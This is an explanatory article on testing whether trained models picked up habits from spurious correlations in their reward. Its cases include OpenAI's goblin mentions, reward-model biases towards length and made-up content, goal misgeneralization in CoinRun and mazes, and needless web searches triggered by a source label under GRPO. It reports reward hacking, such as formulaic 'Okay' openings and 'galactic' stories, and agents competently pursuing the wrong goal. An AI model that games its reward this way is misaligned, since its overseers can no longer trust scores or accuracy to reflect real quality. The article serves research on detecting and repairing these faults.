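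A reward test can't explain why goblins also turned up outside the Nerdy personality, where the reward did not apply. OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the Nerdy prompt and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the habit had probably transferred from responses with the prompt to responses without it. This could happen if developers reuse a model's own rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given texts. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Transfer would produce a parallel rise, but so would any other change in training that encouraged whimsy everywhere. A second training run without the Nerdy reward would be stronger evidence, but OpenAI does not describe one.

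OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt to reduce the mentions. OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much of the increase came from the reward and how much from fine-tuning data that already contained many mentions of goblins, so the increase isn't clear evidence that the habit outlasted its reward.

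### Why one rewrite is not enough

An auditor who wants thousands of edited pairs will probably ask a language model to write them. Even if she tells it to make an answer longer and change nothing else, it will change other things. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o almost always corrects typos, whatever edit it has been asked to make.

They demonstrate the resulting bias with a feature that should not affect the score, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One review, with typos in 30% of its words, began "It wsa great" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. GPT-4o then rewrote the rewrite to start with a vowel again. This version also had no typos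 and scored −5.6, so the difference between the two rewrites is zero, as it should be.

The RATE procedure applies this to a whole dataset:

1. Take an answer that has the feature, and have a language model remove the feature while changing nothing else.
2. Have the model put the feature back into the rewritten answer.
3. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the one without the feature from the score of the one with it. The original's score plays no part.
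4. For answers that lacked the feature, add it first and then remove it, and subtract in the same direction.
5. Average the differences over all the answers.

This works exactly under two assumptions. The side effects of rewriting must not depend on its direction, so the model has to be as likely to fix typos when it adds the feature as when it removes it. And the side effects must add to the score separately from the feature. If f is the part of the score that depends on the feature and on whatever rewriting leaves alone, and g is the part that depends on the side effects, the expected difference is

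[f(with) + average g] − [f(without) + average g] = f(with) − f(without)

The original can't stand in for either rewrite, because its value of g comes from whoever wrote it.

The first assumption can easily fail. If the rewriter adds bullet points whenever it lengthens an answer and removes them whenever it shortens one, a second rewrite can't separate the effect of bullet points from that of length. Reber and colleagues present the two assumptions as sufficient conditions, to show that the method can work, and rely on experiments for further evidence. As they put typos into more of the words in the vowel reviews, the estimates from the simple comparison and the single rewrite drifted away from zero, while RATE's stayed close to it. In another experiment, they used a sentiment classifier as the reward model, since length should hardly affect its scores, and made long reviews increasingly likely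 to be positive. The simple comparison's estimates were badly wrong. Both kinds of rewrite gave effects near zero, but the single rewrite's estimates drifted as the correlation grew.

Rewriting also has more basic problems. When an answer was phrased as a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it. When told to make a neutral question about folding clothes negative, it asked whether they should be "annoyingly the same size". Someone therefore has to read a sample of the rewrites, but rewriting 25,000 reviews twice costs only about $60.

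An auditor can test some features without a rewriter. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) put a fixed phrase before an answer, saying that the speaker was not entirely sure, and left the answer itself unchanged. When the phrase came before the correct answer, the accuracy of five reward models at picking that answer fell by 22.6% on average. All five also scored wrong answers lower with the phrase than without it. This test needs no second rewrite, but a different phrase of the same length would show whether the doubt or just the unusual opening lowered the score.

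### Do reward models favour long answers?

Researchers have measured length more often than any other feature, and their results do not agree. Reber and colleagues applied RATE to several leading reward models and found that length had a much smaller effect than the simple comparison suggested. They conclude that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of how people had measured it. They also looked at a reward model that NCSOFT had designed to correct several biases in an earlier one, including length. By RATE's estimate, it had improved less than it appeared to.

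The paper prints eight randomly chosen forum answers with their scores, which range from about 0.08 to 0.17. These examples are enough to see the mechanism. When each original is compared with its first rewrite, the longer version scores higher in all eight cases, by 0.019 on average. When the two rewrites are compared, the longer version scores higher in five of the eight cases, and its average advantage falls to 0.002. One original was a post about the history of first-person shooters, typed without capital letters. Its score rose from 0.117 to 0.155 when GPT-4o lengthened it and was still 0.147 after GPT-4o shortened it again, so most of the gain remained.

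Eight answers are too few to establish the size of the effect. The instructions "longer" and "shorter" are also imprecise. If the second rewrite cuts less than the first one added, the shortened post is still longer than the original, and part of the remaining gain may be due to length.

Fein and colleagues used mathematics problems, where an answer can be made longer and still be correct. For each problem they took a correct answer (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words), and had a language model expand the correct answer to about 477 words. They then checked how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one. Length affected the results for all five models, though it should not have. The oldest, based on a network called DeBERTa, did no better than chance at the original lengths and preferred the correct answer much more often when it was long.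 Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

One of the newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B, shows why the type of comparison matters. Fein and colleagues class it among the models that overcorrected, yet its scores correlated positively with length across all the answers in a general benchmark (0.267, compared with 0.611 for DeBERTa). An auditor who looked only at that correlation would have concluded that the model rewarded long answers. The two tests used different material, so the model may treat length differently in mathematics and elsewhere. The better answers in the benchmark may also tend to be longer.

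Correlations between length and score among answers to the same prompt are a better guide to training under GRPO. Fein and colleagues generated 64 answers to each of 512 prompts and found that the absolute correlation averaged only 0.10 across the five models. In their edited pairs, only the long answers went through an extra rewrite, so some of the newer models' penalty may be for the rewriter's style.

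Other measurements give mixed results. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that ordinary reward models gave clearly lower scores to longer answers in mathematical reasoning, though this is a correlation with length, not the result of editing the answers. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, gives an effect of −1.13 standard deviations for a Skywork model and −0.02 for ArmoRM. These figures come from only three pairs of answers, and the library's paper warns that serious claims need larger sets.

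An auditor also has to decide how much preference for length is too much. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares reward models with people, so a model can count as biased even if people share some of its preference. It measured a skew towards longer answers of 60.1% for reward models and 33.7% for humans, and retraining the models on edited examples reduced theirs to 45.2%. Fein and colleagues instead require that length not make a reward model prefer a wrong answer to a right one. None of these tests shows whether an agent would stop padding its answers if length were removed from the reward, because that requires retraining the agent.

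### Finding features that nobody suspected

All of these tests require someone to name the feature first. OpenAI discovered its models' habit of mentioning goblins because a researcher happened to have seen some examples. In 2026, several groups tried to make this kind of discovery depend less on luck.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model propose biases and refine them over repeated rounds. The method recovered known biases and found new ones. Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favoured answers with redundant spaces between words and answers with made-up content. A human auditor would probably have thought of made-up content, but it is hard to imagine anyone proposing redundant spaces without having seen that bias.

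Language models are not good at guessing why an answer scored well, so their proposals need testing. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o pairs of answers and asked which behaviours explained the difference in score. They tested each proposed behaviour by adding it to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Only 35–38% of GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests, depending on the reward model. About a quarter would have passed if the scores had moved up or down at random after each edit. When they trained smaller models on the results of such tests, 38–48% of those models' explanations passed.

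Testing in both directions also gives some protection against the problem that RATE addresses. If any rewrite by a language model raises the score, adding the behaviour will raise it whatever the behaviour is, but removing the behaviour will raise it too, so the explanation will fail the test. RATE goes further by estimating how much the behaviour affects the score.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model as its own adversary to find its failures, so they do not need a list of suspected features. Their aim is to repair the reward model, as in much of this work.

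### Repairing the reward

The pairs that reveal a bias can also serve as training data. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method meant to make a reward model robust to irrelevant features without anyone having to name them. A language model first lists the attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy, then rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

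These rewrites may also change irrelevant features, so Crome adds a second kind of pair, made by placing two answers under an unrelated question. For example, a long and a short answer about photosynthesis might both appear under a question about tax law. Neither answers the question, so the pair is labelled a tie, and training corrects a reward model that still scores the long one higher. Srivastava and colleagues report that Crome improved average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, by up to 5.4%, with gains of 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. The method depends on the language model's list of what makes an answer good. A higher benchmark score also doesn't show whether the repaired model still rewards a particular feature, so an auditor would have to test that directly.

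*BiasReducer* (2026) describes a repair that needs fewer resources. The method identifies the attributes the reward model is sensitive to and edits only the final layer, which turns the model's internal representation into a score. On average over five reward models, this raised accuracy on three benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points.

Dynalize leaves the reward model as it is and changes the reward during training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, describe how it works. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent rollouts with their scores, looks for undesirable patterns among the ones that training is reinforcing, and writes at most one new penalty. A second model checks every rollout against the current penalties, and the reward becomes

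reward = reward-model score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

A penalty lapses when none of the sampled rollouts triggers it any more.

They tried this on counselling conversations and short stories. When they trained with the reward model alone, its score kept rising while quality on a separate benchmark rose and then fell. For counselling, the benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and averaged 3.39 late in training, compared with 3.84 under Dynalize at the same stage. The outputs also became formulaic. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

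This is a weaker test of the reward than it looks, because the model that writes the penalties sees only a correlation between high scores and what the rollouts have in common. Openings with "Okay" kept spreading under Dynalize too until a penalty covered them. That shows how the policy responded to the penalty, but it doesn't show that the reward model had been giving higher scores for "Okay". Deleting the word from a few hundred replies and scoring them again would have tested this more directly.

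Baldo and colleagues also tried to fix the reward model by retraining it. They added about 15,000 new pairs to roughly 30,000 existing examples. Each new pair had a high-scoring reply that triggered no penalties and a reply to the same prompt that triggered at least one. The model's accuracy barely changed (78.6%, against 78.5% before). When they trained against the retrained model, quality again fell while the score rose, but the patterns that emerged were mostly new. The paired replies were separate rollouts, not edits of each other, so the reward model could have learned from other differences between them. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume a reward is sound because it has passed a test for every known bias.

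A reward test would miss habits that appear only in text the reward model doesn't score. In the creative-writing run, the share of reasoning traces that named r/WritingPrompts, the forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%. The reward model scored only the finished stories, so adding or deleting the forum's name in the reasoning could not have changed the score.

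## Testing a trained agent with the correlation broken

A frozen-policy test looks at what the agent does, so it also covers text that the reward never scores. The auditor keeps the network's weights fixed, runs the agent on the same tasks with and without the cue, and counts how often the behaviour occurs. The effect of the cue, averaged over tasks, is

effect = P(behaviour | task, cue added) − P(behaviour | task, cue absent)

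The auditor decides where the cue goes, so the cue can't be more common on tasks that call for the behaviour anyway. The agent's weights have to stay fixed during the test, because an agent that kept learning might lose the habit or pick up a new one.

### Why watching the agent is not enough

Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, built a small T-shaped maze with a grass or sand floor and a reward pill at the end of one arm. They trained agent A in mazes where the floor type always matched the pill's side, so the agent could find the pill by looking at either the floor or the pill. They trained agent B on all four combinations of floor and side.

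In mazes where the floor still matched the pill's position, both agents went left with a probability of 0.996 when the pill was on the left. The researchers then moved the pill at random without changing the floor. Agent B still found it with a probability of 0.996, but agent A's probability fell to 0.536 for pills on the left and 0.473 for pills on the right, which is close to chance.

The arithmetic shows why watching could not reveal this. The probability that an agent goes left when it happens to find the pill on the left is

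P(left | pill left) = Σ P(left | floor, pill left) × P(floor | pill left)

where the sum runs over the two floor types. In the old mazes a pill on the left always came with the same floor, so only one term counts, and agent A gets that one right. When the experimenter places the pill, the last factor becomes P(floor), which is one half for each type. Agent A goes left on one floor and right on the other, whatever the pill's position, so the sum is about ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5.

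Moving the pill showed that agent A was not following it, but did not show what the agent was following instead. To find that out, the researchers had to suspect that the floor mattered and vary it separately. Agent A's choice then matched the floor with a probability of at least 0.987. Déletang and colleagues warn that finding the responsible feature can be much harder than discovering that something is wrong.

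In another of their examples, two agents, one red and one blue, step left or right at the same moment. One chooses at random, and the other copies it about 90% of the time. The record of their steps is the same whichever of them leads, so however long an observer watches, the probability that the blue agent leads stays at 0.5. If the experimenter pushes the red agent to the left and the blue one steps right, that probability rises to 0.82.

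An agent can also use its own behaviour to carry a cue forward. In a third maze, a patch of floor at the start showed which way to turn at the far end of a wide corridor. Two agents, one with internal memory and one without, both solved the maze. The agent without memory moved straight to the wall on the correct side and followed it, so its position recorded which way to turn. When the researchers pushed each agent to the opposite wall near the end, the one with memory still turned the right way with a probability of 0.996. The one without memory did so with a probability of 0.107 in one direction and 0.004 in the other. An auditor who changed only the patch of floor would have seen no difference between them. A language model could similarly carry a cue forward in the words it writes early in an answer, so an auditor may need to alter a half-finished answer as well as the prompt.

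### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known frozen-policy test uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Only the coin gives a reward, but an agent that runs to the right will earn it as reliably as one that looks for the coin.

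In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels of this kind, then put the coin in random reachable places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so a count of collected coins needs a baseline. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would pick up an invisible coin. Even agents that had only ever seen the coin at the end missed it less often than the baseline implies, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat.

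In their paper *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. Their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a baseline that moved right at random, sometimes jumping. With so many levels, the gap of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be chance, but skill can explain it even if the agent isn't seeking the coin. A trained agent avoids more of the monsters and lava, so it gets further and passes more coins. Recordings supported this explanation by showing the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Testing the same agent with the coin made invisible gives a better baseline than random movement because the agent's skill stays the same.

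For comparison, Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent that does pursue the coin, using their company's own algorithm, which the paper promotes. This agent scored 71.70%, only about 16 points above a random runner, so the original agent's 3.63 points are a larger part of that gap than they first appear.

The agent might have been heading for the wall rather than simply running right, because the coin always lay next to a wall in training. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. The critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest value just before the wall. An auditor who read the critic's estimates instead of testing behaviour would have wrongly concluded that the agent was heading for the wall.

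The same approach can separate two properties of one object. In a maze game, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs, so colour mattered more than shape.

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it in the test, and further randomisation helped more. But such a small amount of randomisation is not always enough. In another maze, where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, the researchers trained agents with the cheese spread over larger and larger regions around that corner. The agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

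### When the agent fails for another reason

Breaking a correlation can make a task harder, so an agent may fail for reasons unrelated to the cue. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that failed in one test by following the cue and in another for an unrelated reason. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order and had trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and accumulated penalties, even though it could observe its past rewards. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map.

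Both changes lowered the reward, but only the first shows what the agent had been relying on. In goal misgeneralization, an agent competently pursues the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues therefore use the term only if the agent can still do the intended task in the test situation. They provisionally count an agent as capable if a little extra tuning would quickly make it perform well. An auditor can also look for simpler signs, such as whether the agent still gets around obstacles.

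She should also test more than one altered situation. Déletang and colleagues trained an agent to collect a reward that always lay in the southern part of a room. The agent succeeded with a probability of 0.986 when the reward was in the south, 0.711 in the west, 0.507 in the east and 0.230 in the north. Testing only the west would have made the agent look far more adaptable than testing only the north.

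Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, propose an algorithm that looks for harmful reliance on a feature and checks whether the altered task was still possible. It works as follows:

1. Find the critical states, those that the agent values more than any state it could reach with its next action. They usually come just before a large reward.
2. Train comparison policies that can each see only some of the features. A single network can hold them all if a random mask hides different features in each episode.
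3. In each critical state, set one feature at a time to a different value, and keep the altered states that are new to the agent. The novelty score is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has met the state. With the threshold at 0.9, even a state that it met twice (0.71) drops out.
4. Run the agent and the comparison policies from each altered state for a few steps.
5. Flag the state if a comparison policy does much better than the agent. If all of them fail, the change may simply have made the task impossible.

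The algorithm was tested on a game in which a taxi collects a passenger and drives to a destination. The researchers added a description of the passenger that usually matched the destination, and deliberately trained an agent to use the description instead of the destination. The algorithm found 16 critical states and flagged four, all at drop-off, one for each possible destination. In those four states, a comparison policy without access to the description did much better. The algorithm flagged no pick-ups, where the destination doesn't matter yet.

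In their second game, a car waits behind another at a traffic light. They trained an agent to copy the car in front, and when that car drove through a red light, the agent did too. A feature that misleads the agent in one state can be necessary in another. The agent needs to see the other car to avoid a collision, so hiding it everywhere would not be a good repair.

These trials show that Gajcin and Dusparic's method can find a fault they planted, but not how often it would find an unknown one. The researchers chose a handful of feature subsets for the comparison policies and inspected some results by hand. With n features there are 2ⁿ subsets, so a full search soon becomes impractical as n grows.

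### A label that triggers a search

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the frozen-policy test to a language model that could search the web and run Python code. They collected 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset and 500 mathematical questions from DeepMath. Searching tends to help with the factual questions, and running code with the mathematical ones. They then attached a cue to every question of one kind and to none of the other kind.

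One cue was a made-up source label, WEB_INDEX_742, at the start of each factual question. Another was the tag REFERENCE, and a third was an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. None of them indicated whether a question needed a search.

For each cue, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, for 30 steps of GRPO with eight rollouts per question. A rollout scored 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 otherwise. They gave the trained model math questions with and without the cue and counted unneeded searches. Some questions came from GSM8K, a set of school-level problems not used in training.

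| Cue | Test questions | Searches with cue | Searches without cue | Difference | Difference after training without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source label | DeepMath | 22.6% | 2.7% | +19.9 | −0.3 |
| Source label | GSM8K | 40.1% | 0.9% | +39.2 | +1.4 |
| Answer tags | DeepMath | 23.4% | 1.7% | +21.7 | +1.5 |
| Answer tags | GSM8K | 9.5% | 0.0% | +9.5 | +1.8 |
| REFERENCE | DeepMath | 9.5% | 1.8% | +7.7 | +1.0 |
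| REFERENCE | GSM8K | 21.3% | 1.2% | +20.1 | +1.4 |

All eight rollouts in a group had the same label, so GRPO could not have reinforced the label itself. The rollouts did differ in whether they searched, and where searching produced more correct answers, the update made searching more likely after a prompt containing both a factual question and the label. The update did not tie this increase to the question alone, and training included no mathematical questions with the label, which might have corrected any dependence on the label.

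### Untrained and no-cue baselines

A model can respond to a cue without having learned to do so from reward. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a language model, with ten example dialogues in which it had to ask for two unknown values before doing a sum. Given a sum with no unknowns, it still asked "What's 6?" It had learned to ask from the examples in its prompt, without any reinforcement learning.

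Yang and colleagues therefore also tested every cue on the original model before GRPO and on a model trained with GRPO on the same questions without the cue. The original model shows the cue's effect due to earlier training, and the no-cue model shows its effect after ordinary practice with the tools.

These baselines made little difference to the search results, but they changed the conclusion about another cue. During training, the researchers put the shebang "#!/usr/bin/python3", a line that often opens Python scripts, before each mathematical question. They then added it to factual questions and counted unnecessary uses of Python.

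| Model | Python use with shebang | Python use without shebang | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 6.4% | 3.0% | +3.4 |
| Trained without the cue | 7.9% | 3.8% | +4.1 |
| Trained with the cue | 8.5% | 3.3% | +5.2 |

An auditor who tested only the last model would have found an effect of 5.2 points and might have blamed the training. Most of it was there before. The model had presumably seen the line in front of a great deal of Python code long before anyone applied GRPO. The part that belongs to training with the cue is a difference between two differences:

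effect of cued training = cue effect after cued training − cue effect after no-cue training

This difference is 1.1 points (5.2 − 4.1) for the shebang and 37.8 points (39.2 − 1.4) for the source label on GSM8K. On 2Wiki, a second set of factual questions, the no-cue model reacted to the shebang more than the cued model did (5.3 points against 4.6). However, the paper gives the same figures for the no-cue model's response to a different cue on 2Wiki, so one of those entries may be a copying error.

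A difference of one point is too small to support a conclusion, especially because the researchers ran each training only once. They also varied how consistently the answer-tag cue went with factual questions. At 50%, the cue carried no information about the kind of question but still raised searches on DeepMath by 2.1 points, so differences of about that size could be noise.

### Competence or meaning?

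The other code-related cues also had little effect. A header from a Jupyter notebook, a common tool for running Python, lowered unneeded Python use on Natural Questions by 0.3 points, and the tag CODE raised it by 0.7. Yet these cues had appeared with mathematical questions as consistently as the search cues had with factual ones.

Yang and colleagues think the reason is competence. Over the 30 steps, accuracy on factual validation questions rose from about 45% to about 75%, while accuracy on mathematical ones stayed between 45% and 50%. In their view, the model associates a cue with a tool only if it learns to use the tool well. But the code cues might also have been weaker. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers swapped the cues, putting code-related ones on factual questions and search-related ones on mathematical questions.

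| | Factual questions (accuracy improved) | Mathematical questions (accuracy did not improve) |
|---|---|---|
| Search-related cue in training | +7.7 to +39.2 | −1.2 to +2.2 |
| Code-related cue in training | 0.0 to +3.5 | −0.3 to +5.2 |

The figures are the cue's effect, in percentage points, on unneeded searches after factual training and on unneeded Python use after mathematical training. The effect was large only when performance on the task improved and the cue had a matching meaning. The model could have learned to treat a code-related cue on factual questions as a signal to search, but it mostly didn't. The notebook header's +3.5 may understate its effect, because the no-cue model searched 2.2 points less when the header was present.

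The swap is good evidence that the meaning of the cue matters. The evidence on competence is weaker, because nobody varied competence while holding the task fixed. Factual and mathematical questions differ in their subject, their tool and much else. "Competence" may also be the wrong word, since the model was already answering nearly half of the mathematical questions correctly. Perhaps running code made little difference to its score on them. GRPO would then have done little to increase the use of code, so there would have been no growing habit for the model to link to the cue. Training the model until it improves at mathematics with Python, and then repeating the test, would help to decide between these explanations.

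### How many exceptions are enough

The answer-tag cue's effect on DeepMath was 21.7 points when the cue always accompanied factual questions, 12.1 points when it did so 90% of the time, 11.7 at 80% and zero at 70%. Yang and colleagues suggest a threshold, but its position is uncertain because there was only one run at each level.

In CoinRun, exceptions in 2% of levels were enough for a large improvement, but here exceptions in 20% of cued questions left more than half of the effect. One likely reason is that exceptions do little to remove a habit unless the habit reduces the agent's reward in those cases. An agent that runs past a moved coin gets no reward, so each such level discourages running right. A model that searches needlessly on a mathematical question still gets full reward if its answer is correct.

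Exceptions can also be too few to correct a learned reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) uses grid-world tasks to study this, including some where the goal had its usual position or colour in about 90% of training situations. Across its tasks, reward functions learned from preferences often favoured the correlated feature over the real goal. An agent trained on such a reward would fail a frozen-policy test because of the faulty reward, but only a reward test could show that this was the cause.

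### Correct answers can hide the habit

A model can search, ignore what it finds and still answer correctly, so someone who monitored only accuracy could easily miss a rise in unneeded searches. With the source label, unneeded searches on GSM8K rose by 39.2 points, while accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, from 84.4% to 83.0%. On DeepMath, unneeded searches rose by 19.9 points and accuracy fell by 0.6.

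Déletang and colleagues describe a similar habit in a grid world with a key and a reward behind a door. They trained one agent only with closed doors, and it still fetched the key when the door was open. It reached the reward whenever that counted towards its score, so the habit showed only in its route.

The answer tags lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 11.8 points, from 93.4% to 81.6%. The extra searches can't account for all of the fall. The search rate rose by only 9.5 points, so even if every extra search had spoiled a correct answer, the instruction must have changed something else in the answers too. An auditor therefore needs to count the behaviour itself, because accuracy can stay the same despite a habit or change because of a different one.

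The researchers removed the effect by penalising needless tool calls. A second model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each call was necessary, and each unnecessary one reduced the score by 0.5. A correct answer with one needless search now earned 0.5 instead of 1, so GRPO could distinguish it from a correct answer without one. After training with this penalty, the model searched on at most 0.3% of mathematical questions, with or without the cue, and its accuracy was mostly similar or better. But the paper reports the penalised model's results only for mathematics, so they don't show whether it still searched when a factual question required it. A model that had stopped searching altogether would have done just as well on this test.

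### What a null result shows

If adding the cue changes nothing, the cue had no measurable effect on this behaviour in the situations the auditor tried. She may have missed an effect because she used too few questions, or the agent may not have learned the behaviour yet. The code-related cues had almost no effect after 30 steps, but if Yang and colleagues are right about competence, they might start to matter once the model gets better at using Python. A null result for one checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) therefore doesn't rule out an effect in later ones.

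Sometimes the cue cannot affect the agent's behaviour in the situation being tested. The taxi agent relied on the passenger's description, but no test at the pick-up point could have shown this. A second cue, such as a distinctive layout on the same questions, may also trigger the behaviour by itself. The auditor would then have to remove both cues, as with two rewards that can each maintain a habit.

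She can make a null result more informative by planting a cue that should affect the model's behaviour. For example, she could train a copy of the model with the source label on its factual questions and run the same test on it. If the test detects the label's effect but finds none for the suspected cue, it was at least capable of finding an effect of that size. A null result still covers only the cue she varied. A model that doesn't react to a tag in its prompt might react to a change in what it believes about its grader.

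## Continuing training after the reward stops favouring the behaviour

A frozen-policy test can show that an agent has a habit and what triggers it, but not whether the habit would fade if the reward stopped favouring it. To find that out, the auditor has to change the reward and train again. Retraining the model from before reinforcement learning shows whether the habit would arise under the new reward, while continuing to train the finished agent shows whether it persists. The results can differ because a reward that neither encourages nor discourages the habit may not produce it in a new agent, but may also fail to remove it from an agent that already has it.

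Restarting training from the beginning removes the behaviour only if the training data is also free of it. GPT-5.5, for example, never had the Nerdy personality but trained on data that already mentioned goblins.

### Building a decorrelated reward

Suppose that in a group of 16 answers, 8 are right and score 1, and 8 are wrong and score 0. The phrase "as expected" appears in 6 of the right answers and 2 of the wrong ones. Each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1, so the advantages of the answers with the phrase add up to +4. The update therefore favours the phrase, even though the reward doesn't depend directly on it.

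Resampling can remove this association. The auditor keeps two right and two wrong answers with the phrase, and two right and two wrong answers without it. The advantages of the answers with the phrase now add up to zero, and every remaining answer keeps its true score. But this discards half the data and fails if every right answer contains the phrase. She could instead keep all 16 answers and triple the weight of the rarer kinds, but this also triples the weight of anything else peculiar to those answers.

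Another method is to shuffle rewards among answers that a separate judge rates as equally good. This preserves the relation between quality and reward, and on average it removes any bonus for the phrase at a given level of quality. In a small group, answers with the phrase can still get higher rewards by chance. Shuffling also randomises the reward for any merit that the judge overlooked. It changes nothing in the example above, because all the right answers already have the same reward.

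The auditor can also estimate the feature's effect on the score and subtract it:

new reward = old reward − b × amount of the feature

This keeps all other differences between answers, including those nobody has measured, but it depends on getting b right. Among the 2,000 rollouts in the introductory example, the phrase had a ΔP of 0.30 but no effect of its own, so subtracting 0.30 would penalise the phrase. *CoLD* (2025) lists several versions of this method for length. The simplest is a penalty proportional to length. Others subtract the average reward of answers of similar length, or fit a weighted regression to them, so the effect of length doesn't have to be linear. A local average still can't separate the effect of length from the effect of better content, which longer answers may have.

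Finally, the experimenter can have a rewriter add the feature to each answer that lacks it and remove it from each answer that has it, score both versions, and use the average score as the reward for either one. The agent then earns the same reward whichever version it writes, even if the feature's effect varies from answer to answer. This requires a rewrite and a second scoring for every rollout. If the rewriter also fixes typos, as GPT-4o did for Reber and colleagues, the average will include the effect of the typos.

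Of these four methods, only resampling removes an association with reward that arises because the feature accompanies good answers. The other three remove only the direct reward for the feature, so an agent might learn to use the phrase again under any of them.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which the reward added points for desirable behaviours to points for correctness. At step 1302, the reward was still rising while accuracy fell. The paper proposes awarding the behavioural points only when the answer is correct. Wrong answers then earn nothing for the behaviours, but the behaviours still predict reward among correct answers. The fix therefore differs from decorrelation, though the two are easy to confuse, because it leaves in place the contingency that an auditor wants to break.

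### Why a neutral reward may leave a habit alone

GRPO belongs to the policy-gradient methods, which adjust a model's weights in the direction that raises expected reward. In the basic version, each sampled output y contributes its reward R multiplied by ∇log π(y), the direction that makes y more likely. If the reward is independent of the output, its average c can stand in for R:

E[R ∇log π(y)] = c Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = c Σ ∇π(y) = c ∇(Σ π(y)) = c ∇1 = 0

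The last step holds because the probabilities of all outputs always add up to 1. The expected update is therefore zero for any policy. Apart from random drift, a habit stays as common as it was, whether it appears in 99% of answers or 5%.

GRPO's update also disappears when all the rewards in a group are identical. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the advantages add up to zero even when the rewards differ, so one rollout can have a positive advantage only if another has a negative one.

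Training under a neutral reward can thus leave the rate of the behaviour at 5% in a fresh model and 99% in a finished agent. If the old reward produced the habit, only training the fresh model will show this. If a finished agent keeps the habit under a neutral reward, that is therefore not evidence that the habit never depended on reward.

This argument covers only direct pressure on the behaviour. A decorrelated reward usually still favours something, such as correct answers, and learning to give those answers can also change the behaviour, because the same weights produce both.

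### Adding a cost

A cost gives the update a direction. Consider a policy with only two actions, the habit and an alternative, and let p be the probability of the habit. A softmax policy with two actions sets p through a single number, the logit θ, with p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). If the habit earns R₁ and the alternative R₀, the expected reward is pR₁ + (1 − p)R₀. The slope of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), so

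expected change in θ ∝ p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀)

When the habit lowers reward, R₁ is less than R₀ and θ falls. The expected change in θ is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so the same difference in reward changes θ about 25 times more slowly at p = 0.99. With a small, constant learning rate, getting from 99% to 90% takes about seven times as many updates as getting from 90% to 50%. An auditor who stops too early will see little change and may conclude that the habit doesn't respond to reward.

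The effect is small because the alternative is rare. When 99% of rollouts show the habit, the probability that all eight in a group show it is 0.99⁸, or about 92%, and such a group contains no alternative to compare the habit with. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes the extreme case of a model that always gives the same wrong answer. Because the model never samples the correct answer, the reward can't push it to change.

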